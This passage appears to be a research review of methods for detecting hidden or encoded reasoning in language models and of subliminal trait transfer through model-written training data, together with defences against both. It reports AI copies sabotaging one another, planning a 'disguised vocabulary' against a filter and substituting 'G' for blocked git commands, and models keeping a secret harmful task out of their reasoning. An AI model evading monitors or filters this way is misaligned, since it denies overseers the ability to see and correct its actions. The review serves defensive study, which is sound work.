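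Westphal and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the original model would exceed it by chance 5% of the time, and flagged a model only if it exceeded the threshold at every layer they tracked. A linear probe flagged all five models except Qwen3-14B, and a small neural network flagged all except Llama-3.1-8B. After the models were trained further to avoid detection, neither probe flagged any of them, although both flagged models again on a narrow set of near-identical prompts.

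The 5% false-alarm rate is for the unmodified model, but a company is more likely to be choosing among models that somebody has fine-tuned for ordinary reasons. Innocent fine-tuning could also make some prompt contents easier to read out, so the false-alarm rate for those models might be higher. Flagging a model when either probe fires also gives more chances for a false alarm than using one probe.

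Probes need more access than the other methods. The developer must have the weights, an original version of the model for comparison, and many prompts containing known secrets of the kind the model might leak. Probes suit passwords or account numbers better than encoded reasoning, where the developer would have to guess which intermediate values the model was storing. Even if the guess were correct, the probe wouldn't show that the value was hidden in the text, because it would also find a value that the model had worked out internally but never written into the text.

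### Which tests to run first

A scan for unexpected characters takes almost no compute and found every payload hidden in such characters in the tests by Dimgba and Williams, so it makes sense to run it on all text. Statistical tests take more compute than the scan but less than the other methods. They are most useful when the developer has an exact reference, such as a trusted copy of the model, and can pool many texts from the same source. As with odd wording, most alarms may be false, so an alarm should lead to a closer look rather than an accusation.

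Measuring the gap takes more work because the developer has to write questions about specific harms, collect correct answers, and run at least two models with and without each text. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening texts with statistical tests that take little work and using the gap for targeted assessment. But the developer would then never measure the gap for a text whose hidden code passed the screening. The developer should therefore also measure it on a random sample of texts that passed, especially from tasks where hidden reasoning would do the most damage.

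If a gap appears, the developer can check whether the text is merely difficult by giving the sentinel more time to think and repeating the test with other sentinels. Probes are worth the effort when the developer has the model's weights and is looking for a particular kind of secret. A developer who can also retrain the model can paraphrase its reasoning and test whether a model trained on the paraphrases learns as much as one trained on the original.

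## Testing a released model's reasoning for hidden content

The company that trained a model can test its reasoning by training new copies of the model, which most outsiders can't do. If something in the wording helps the model reach the right answer, a copy trained on paraphrased reasoning should do worse than one trained on the original. Roger ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at Anthropic in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025). Anthropic has since reported the same test for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

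The results support part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, discusses steganography under the claim that Opus 4.6 cannot undermine the tests of its own alignment. A model that could plan in coded text might be able to undermine them.

### How the test works

Roger started with 10,000 chains of thought in which an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a copy saved partway through training) had solved maths problems correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased each one. Roger then fine-tuned two copies of the base model, which had not yet been trained to reason at length or hold a conversation. One copy trained on the original texts and the other on the paraphrases, and each learned to write its reasoning in the style of its examples. Both copies then answered questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, without a paraphraser.

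A simpler test would leave the model unchanged and paraphrase each paragraph of its reasoning before it writes the next. Roger tried this in early experiments, but the interruptions alone seemed to distract the model. Asking it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing them, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, so a drop after paraphrasing would have been weak evidence of hidden content. Roger later suggested first training a copy of the model on reasoning divided into blocks, so that it would be used to the format, then paraphrasing the blocks as it worked.

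### The first results

The two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same. By an estimate Roger gave in reply to a comment, the copy trained on paraphrases was about 1.4 percentage points behind. Without any written reasoning, accuracy was more than 50 points lower.

A small gap doesn't prove that a code contributed little, because the paraphraser may have removed only part of it. After reading the paraphrases, Roger judged that they had broken at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the later reasoning. If so, the whole code could add at most about five times the gap, or 7 points. A gap of 5 points would have worried him much more, because by the same arithmetic the code could add up to 25 points, about half of what written reasoning adds.

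This limit is uncertain because the figure of one fifth is a judgement and the calculation does not account for sampling error. With 1,500 answers from each copy, if accuracy is about 90%, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. The true gap could be as large as 3.5 points, which would raise the limit to about 18.

Roger also points out that a little readable reasoning might provide most of the 50-point benefit, in which case a model could do a lot of its thinking in code without the scores changing much. For a developer worried about secret planning, how much of the thinking is hidden matters more than how much of the score depends on the hidden part.

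Several other experiments supported the main result:

- With four weaker base models in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, scores were much lower, but training on originals or paraphrases still made little difference.
- Copies trained to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 first, did badly. The benefit therefore came from what the reasoning contained, not just from the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens.
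- Deleting 5% of the words at random before training lowered scores slightly, and deleting 20% lowered them much more. A fragile code in the originals should have made them suffer more than the paraphrases, but there was no significant difference. Roger calls this evidence ambiguous, because base models have trouble learning from badly damaged text.

Paraphrasing the reasoning in separate chunks gave slightly worse scores than paraphrasing it whole. This could be because the chunked paraphrases were less consistent in style, or because Roger didn't filter out those that were much longer or shorter than the original, a step that removed about a tenth of the texts in the main experiment. It could also be because chunking removed more of a hidden code.

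The experiment was partly a response to people who expected a lot of hidden reasoning because English is an inefficient way to think. A model that has to keep its reasoning short could save space by packing extra steps into the wording. Roger thinks the results mostly rule this out for models under mild pressure to be brief. However, the model in the experiment had a fairly generous token limit, and he agrees that the test is worth repeating with a lower limit.

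### Later tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's later tests followed the same procedure with small changes. In all four cases, the copy trained on paraphrases scored about as well as the copy trained on originals.

| Model | Chains of thought | Paraphraser | Test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 11,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2025 |
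| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 with new instructions | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 9,000 | The same as for Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own maths benchmark |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the paraphraser's instructions so that it would repeat large chunks of the original less often. The older paraphraser had evidently copied some passages, and any code hidden in their wording would have reached both copies of the model. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are therefore weaker evidence than the two later results.

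In the three later tests, each copy answered every question 16 times. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each copy gave 480 answers. If both copies were right about 90% of the time, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 4 points, even if all the answers were independent. "Very similar" scores could therefore hide a gap of a few points, the size Roger said would concern him. The test also becomes less sensitive as scores approach 100%, because the wording can't raise them much further.

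From the Mythos Preview results, Anthropic concludes that most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on maths tasks is "likely human-understandable". This conclusion is reasonable and fairly modest, since it covers only maths and most, though not all, of the information.

### Codes that the test could miss

In a table comparing ways of detecting steganography, Anwar and colleagues list Roger's test as able to detect codes that leave a text's statistics unchanged, but not codes that survive paraphrasing. If the paraphrases still contain the code, both copies can learn it and will score the same.

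A paraphrase can preserve information carried by the order of a model's steps, as one of the examples Roger printed shows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has to find the fourth corner of a rectangle, and starts by calculating the differences between the three known corners. The paraphrase rewords the sentences but keeps the three calculations in the same order. Six orders are possible, so the choice of order could carry about 2.6 bits. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding information this way, but the test couldn't have detected it.

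This limitation matters because it applies to the clearest case of encoded reasoning by a leading model. GPT-5.5 hid its working in the knapsack packings. A faithful paraphrase keeps those packings, so Roger's test would probably find nothing. Roger says he is more worried about codes in the meaning of a text than in its wording, though he guesses that current models use equally little of either.

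A code in the wording could also survive paraphrasing in a new form. Suppose a model uses a numbered list to record one result and dashes to record another, and the paraphraser always turns numbers into bullets and dashes into plain sentences. The two results would still look different in the new text, and a copy could learn to use the new signals. To prevent this, Roger told the paraphraser to follow rules for a standard style and let it choose its words with some randomness. Always using bullets, or using them at random half the time, would break the link between format and result. He acknowledges that it's unclear how close the real paraphraser came to this.

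All four tests also used Claude models to paraphrase other Claude models, and related models may share codes. Roger would be "very surprised" if Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise and keep a code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned, but he agrees that other paraphrasers would be worth trying. One obstacle was that it was very hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to paraphrase long texts at all.

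### When the copies don't match the original

The test can also fail if the copy trained on the original reasoning doesn't learn the code. The released model may have developed the code over a long period of reinforcement learning, but the copy is fine-tuned on only about 10,000 examples. Schulz and colleagues found that learning disguised reasoning through fine-tuning can take thousands of steps. If neither copy can use the code, their scores will match even if the released model depends on it.

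Comparing the copies with the model that wrote the reasoning can partly check for a code that the copies couldn't learn. If the model relied on such a code, both copies should do worse than it does. Anthropic made this comparison for Opus 4.5 and found that the copy trained on original reasoning did slightly worse. The company suggests that this may be because the copy's training examples kept only the final boxed answer from each reply to the user. That is plausible, but a code that was hard to learn would also make the copy do worse.

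Paraphrasing can also damage reasoning that contains no code, which would lower a copy's score. In another of Roger's examples, the model correctly works out that csc 330° is −2 and decides to double-check. The paraphraser turned that remark into "This is wrong." A copy trained on many such texts might start to abandon correct answers. Such damage makes a large gap in scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't undermine a result where the scores are nearly equal, unless the paraphrases also helped in some other way. For example, a more standard style might be easier to learn from, which could make up for the loss of a code.

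A code might also help a model during training and then stop being necessary. Roger compares this to how a small model can learn more efficiently from a stronger model's reasoning than from practising by itself. The model could have used a code to get better at maths, then written out its improved methods in plain English, from which both copies could learn them. Roger thinks it would be surprising for a code to be useful only during training.

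The best way to measure the test's sensitivity would be to run it on a model known to reason in a code hidden in its wording. Researchers could teach a model such a code, confirm that the model depends on it, and measure how much lower the copy trained on paraphrases scores. Neither Roger's post nor the relevant sections of the three system cards describe such a check. Without one, it is hard to work out from near-equal scores how much hidden reasoning there could be at most.

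### Tasks and checkpoints outside the test

All the reasoning in these tests came from maths problems solved without tools. Maths is useful for testing because answers are easy to mark and written reasoning helps a lot. But an agent that writes code and searches the web makes many more arbitrary choices that could carry information, and it has more reason to hide something than a model solving a maths problem. A model might also learn a code in one type of task and never use it in another.

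Anthropic also tested an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview rather than the final model, because the procedure takes a lot of resources. It notes that most of the reinforcement learning had already happened by then, and expects that encoded reasoning would develop gradually if it developed at all. That expectation is probably right for a code that a model has to discover for itself. But when Schulz and colleagues described a code in the prompt, a large model went from ordinary performance to perfect answers within 30 training steps. A late change in training could conceivably have a similar effect.

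The Mythos Preview card also warns that the likely absence of a code doesn't mean the model writes down everything a monitor would need. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to do an ordinary task and secretly complete a harmful one. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time. Mythos Preview completed the secret task undetected in about 4% to 5% of attempts in the realistic setting, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6 against the same, stronger monitor. Anthropic attributes this advantage to Mythos Preview keeping the secret task out of its reasoning.

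These models passed the retraining test but still got better at leaving things out of their reasoning. Comparing the original reasoning with a paraphrase doesn't reveal a plan that appears in neither.

### What the June card measured instead

The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, lists no retraining test in its contents. Neither does the September card for the next version. Testing the June model would have been particularly useful because its reasoning is dense and occasionally illegible.

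Anthropic instead tested how well Mythos 5 could control its reasoning when asked, for example by avoiding a certain word while answering a hard question. The UK AI Security Institute ran the same kind of test and found that Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 showed much more control with a prompt that the institute had tuned to elicit it than with the standard prompt.

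Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 maths and physics questions that have a limited number of known solutions, and whenever it answered correctly, checked whether its reasoning contained one of them. Mythos 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models. The test would expose a model that left out the real steps or wrote them illegibly, but not one that wrote out the expected solution while also using the wording to work on something else.

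The controllability tests measure what a model can do on request, while the retraining test checks whether it already depends on the wording of its reasoning. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so the controllability tests don't replace the retraining test. But the retraining test misses the risk that a model may be able to hide its reasoning and hasn't yet had an incentive to, which the controllability tests do cover.

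The two organisations drew different conclusions from their wider testing. The institute expected Mythos 5 to be harder to monitor than any other Anthropic model. Anthropic agreed that it was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but thought it was about as hard to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to the tasks and monitors each organisation used.

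### The "disguised vocabulary" episode

In one case, copies of Mythos 5 shut down each other's programs and planned, unprompted, to use a "disguised vocabulary" to avoid a keyword filter that didn't exist. Anthropic reports that the copies were sharing files, utilities and a limit on how often they could call an outside service. To protect themselves, some gave new programs misleading names, launched what they called "decoy" processes, or wrote scripts that ran in the background and shut down duplicates.

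The episode shows that a model may decide to change its wording when it believes a monitor is interfering with its task. These copies were trying to finish some maths, and nobody had trained or instructed them to evade monitoring in this situation. Anthropic doesn't describe the vocabulary or report whether anyone found it hard to understand, so the episode isn't evidence of a working code. A plan to avoid keywords is also much simpler than one to fool a monitor that reads for meaning. Anthropic observed only one such conflict between agents in the internal traffic it monitored.

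Another case in the same card involved a real filter, a security program that was blocking commands such as "git" (a common tool for managing code). Mythos 5 defined the letter G to mean "git" and used G in its commands instead. This disguised the model's actions rather than its reasoning, and anyone reading the commands could see through it. But small models discovered the same simple substitution when training penalised certain words, and here a leading model used it during ordinary work. Attempts to get around restrictions, such as this one, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

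The models in both cases were responding to a filter that looked for particular words. Developers who use such filters should expect some models to try to avoid them by rewording, and should have another monitor that reads the surrounding reasoning. The second monitor is useful only as long as models keep stating their plans in their reasoning, which depends partly on how developers train them.

### When grading sees the chain of thought

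If the grader sees a model's reasoning, training can teach the model to hide its intentions. When a model cheats, reasoning that openly discusses the cheating may score lower than reasoning that doesn't mention it, and training will then favour the second. This can happen without the model intending to deceive.

Anthropic tries to prevent a model's reasoning from affecting its reward, but hasn't always succeeded. Anthropic says it did not reward or penalize Opus 4.5 for the content of its reasoning during reinforcement learning. For Opus 4.6, it reported that a technical error let reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly towards the end of training. The Mythos Preview card mentions an "inadvertent influence on model reasoning during training", and the June card says that technical errors affected "a small fraction" of episodes for Mythos 5.

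A low percentage of affected episodes isn't enough to judge how much harm was done. In a hypothetical training run of ten million episodes, 0.01% would be 1,000 episodes. In all the affected episodes for Opus 4.6, simulated users asked for long reports on topics related to misuse, so the pressure was concentrated on a sensitive subject. The retraining test used only maths, so it couldn't have detected effects on that subject.

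Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks for a model of that ability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Two months later, it reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of Mythos 5, a more capable model.

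A model can pick up habits from another model whose reasoning was graded, even if its own never was. Some of Anthropic's earlier training methods could in principle have penalised unwanted content in the reasoning directly. Anthropic stopped using them for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but both models learned from reasoning written by earlier Claude models. Most of the reasoning Opus 4.6 learned from came from Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggests that learning from this earlier reasoning may be one reason the newer models don't reliably mention their secret tasks in SHADE-Arena.

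## Checking training data written by another model

Many models, including Claude Opus 4.6, learn partly from text that another model wrote. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another model's traits from text with no mention of them, so a developer can't reliably keep out unwanted traits by reading the text and removing anything objectionable. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

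### How a trait passes from teacher to student

The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt (a standing instruction) tells the teacher to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything else.
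3. The student, which is the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

Training on lists of numbers might change a model's favourite animal for unrelated reasons. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore also trained control students on data from a teacher given a neutral instruction.

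*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Traits also passed through computer code and through written reasoning on maths problems. In another experiment, the teachers had learned to behave badly across many subjects. Their students picked up the bad behaviour from number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

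Egan and colleagues added seven kinds of data, including lists of colours, names and minerals, and summaries of news stories. Traits transferred in every task, but unevenly. With news summaries, a love of whales transferred almost completely, while a love of giraffes did not transfer at all.

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student stayed at the original model's level.

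Subliminal learning differs from steganography in that nobody chooses a message and nobody decodes one. The student model never infers that the numbers it trains on came from a model that loves owls. But the data still carry information in their surface form, which a filter that checks only meaning misses.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and student model that start from the same weights. As Egan and colleagues summarise it, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs.

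A simplified version shows why. Let the student have the starting weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jₓδ, where the matrix Jₓ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

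Δ = η Σ JₓᵀJₓδ,

where the sum runs over the inputs. The student moves in the teacher's direction if the product of the two changes is positive:

Δ · δ = η Σ ‖Jₓδ‖².

A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for these inputs. The calculation doesn't require the inputs to be related to the trait. It fails if the two models have different starting weights, because most of the difference between their outputs is then unrelated to δ.

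A small image classifier shows the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher that learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has spare outputs that nobody trains. The spare outputs change anyway, because they share the network's earlier layers with the digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns to copy only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), the network has ten digit outputs and three spare ones, and the student trains on 60,000 noise images. Cloud and colleagues' student recognised more than half of real digits without training on any, whereas guessing would score about 10%.

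The theorem supports the language-model experiments less strongly. It covers only one small training step, while real training takes many, and it doesn't guarantee that the student's behaviour will show the trait. Also, in most of the experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for teachers of this kind. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activations in a fairly constant direction, known as a steering vector. The shift makes the model talk about cats, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift, which then affects what it says about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher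 while it wrote the data, almost nothing transferred. The preference also failed to transfer for four animals whose steering vectors had no effect when added directly to the model. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Which parts of the data carry the effect

Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that certain numbers are entangled with certain animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a particular number more likely. Schrodi and colleagues then found that the effect survived without the entangled tokens. They traced it to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different things. Nief and colleagues report that hiding these positions from the student during training eliminated the effect. But a developer would need to know the trait to find them.

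Some models can pick up a teacher's bias just because the teacher uses certain numbers more often. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. Training on the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Shuffling the numbers is therefore not a dependable defence.

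In one common method, there is no teacher text to filter because the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred this way too, with less training. Leaving the names of ten animals out of the comparison between the two models' probabilities greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model.

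### When the student is a different model

Most attempts to transfer a trait between unrelated models have failed or had weak effects. In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron student learned nothing about counting letters from a Qwen teacher, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control. This fits Blank and colleagues' explanation, since the same preference would affect each model's choice of numbers differently.

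Tang and colleagues used number lists and many training settings to test which shared features matter. The table shows how often a student became more likely than all of its controls to name the target animal, and the median gain in those runs.

| Student compared with teacher | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
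| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (both Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So a shared starting point isn't necessary, but transfer is far weaker without one. The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between unlike models is even smaller. There were exceptions, such as one student with different starting weights and a different data order that gained 61 points.

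*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in ordinary prose. It transferred between model families, and paraphrasing by a separate model usually weakened it without removing it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that data of this kind keep subtle traces of the preference, which people and models can often identify by reading. Such traces would explain both results, since a different model can learn from them and a faithful paraphrase preserves them. A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* would prefer to reserve the name "subliminal learning" for the effect that doesn't transfer between different models.

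### Whether rewriting or mixing the data stops it

Studies of paraphrasing seem to disagree partly because they paraphrased different things. Gisler and colleagues used the biased teacher as the paraphraser. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, had it reword sentences about other subjects, and kept only the faithful paraphrases. A student trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gain was 18.1 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The gains for eagles were 11.1 and 12.8 points respectively, but three other animals showed little or no effect. This is strong evidence that wording alone can carry a trait, but it doesn't show that an unbiased paraphraser would fail to remove one.

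Schrodi and colleagues paraphrased the questions instead of the answers, and this reduced the transfer. Neither experiment covers the case that matters most to a developer, where an unbiased model from another family rewrites data that have no readable traces. If the new wording doesn't depend on the teacher's, the rewrite should remove the effect. But the student would then learn from the paraphraser's wording, so a paraphraser with a trait of its own could pass that trait on.

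Mixing in unbiased data weakens the effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) replaced varying shares of a biased dataset with unbiased numbers, and the student's preference generally faded as the unbiased share grew. If a developer has several datasets for one task and only a minority carry the trait, the developer can also train a separate model on each and use their consensus answer. Egan and colleagues point out that this suppresses the trait in the answers but doesn't remove it from the affected models.

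Feng and colleagues found that adding more data from the same teacher makes the problem worse. They also tested whether it would help to limit how much training can change the student, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student whose weights could all change named cats 3% of the time, while one with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time.

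Avoiding LoRA isn't a reliable defence either, because full training can also transfer a trait given enough data. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and is strongest with a medium-sized add-on, but Feng and colleagues found that this peak disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each add-on size.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

Asking a model to read the data doesn't work well. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from number datasets and let it propose instructions that might have produced them, with a score for each proposal. In 20 runs, it never named the animal.

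Their own method, SALVE, uses the student's base model to search for the teacher's instruction. If P is the distribution of the teacher's answers and Pₛ the model's distribution under instruction s, the average number of bits needed to encode an answer is

L(s) = H(P) + D(P‖Pₛ).

The first term is fixed, and the relative entropy is zero when s is the teacher's own instruction. SALVE first tunes a block of numbers in place of the instruction to make the data as predictable as possible. It then asks the model to describe this block in words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

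SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best earlier method. It also worked on data from which students had failed to learn the trait, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that data are clean. It was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. This limitation is serious because developers will often worry about traits the teacher acquired in training.

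Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights. Their method, STIFLE, trains the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The datasets teach different skills, but the trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change in weights and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to the directions that vary most.

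Removing this direction got rid of the animal preference without harming performance on the tasks. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer can see what the trait is. But the method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. Egan and colleagues tested it on one seven-billion-parameter model. Their teachers had the same instruction for every task, so the method may miss a trait that appears only in certain situations.

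A simpler audit might be possible. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the weight changes suggested by a steered teacher's data correlate with the teacher's steering vector.

### Checks before and after training

A developer should first find out where the data came from, including which model wrote it (the teacher), what that model started from and what instructions it had. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits. A low score is only partly reassuring. Tang and colleagues found that moving statements of a preference from the end of a teacher's training documents to the start left the teacher about equally biased but substantially reduced how much of the bias it passed on. The developer therefore also needs to know how the teacher was trained.

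If the teacher and student share a base model, switching one of them to a different family should remove most of the subliminal effect. It won't remove readable traces, so the data still need an ordinary filter. This defence isn't available when a model is trained on data it generated itself.

A developer can also paraphrase the data before training, preferably with a trusted model unrelated to both teacher and student. Anthropic's retraining tests suggest that this reduces accuracy on maths reasoning only slightly. Lists of numbers have no wording to paraphrase, but an ordinary program can often generate them instead.

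After training, the developer should compare the student with a control trained on data from a neutral teacher. The result can depend on the system prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but 0.9% of the time when the prompt called it Qwen. Tests should therefore use the system prompts from both training and deployment. If the data contain written reasoning, some questions should ask for it too, because Egan and colleagues saw little of the trait otherwise.

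Feng and colleagues recommend testing the student model with everyday requests, such as asking for a short story, as well as direct questions. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in ordinary answers. For traits that nobody has thought to ask about, a developer can try SALVE and STIFLE, though researchers have tested them only on models with up to about eight billion parameters.
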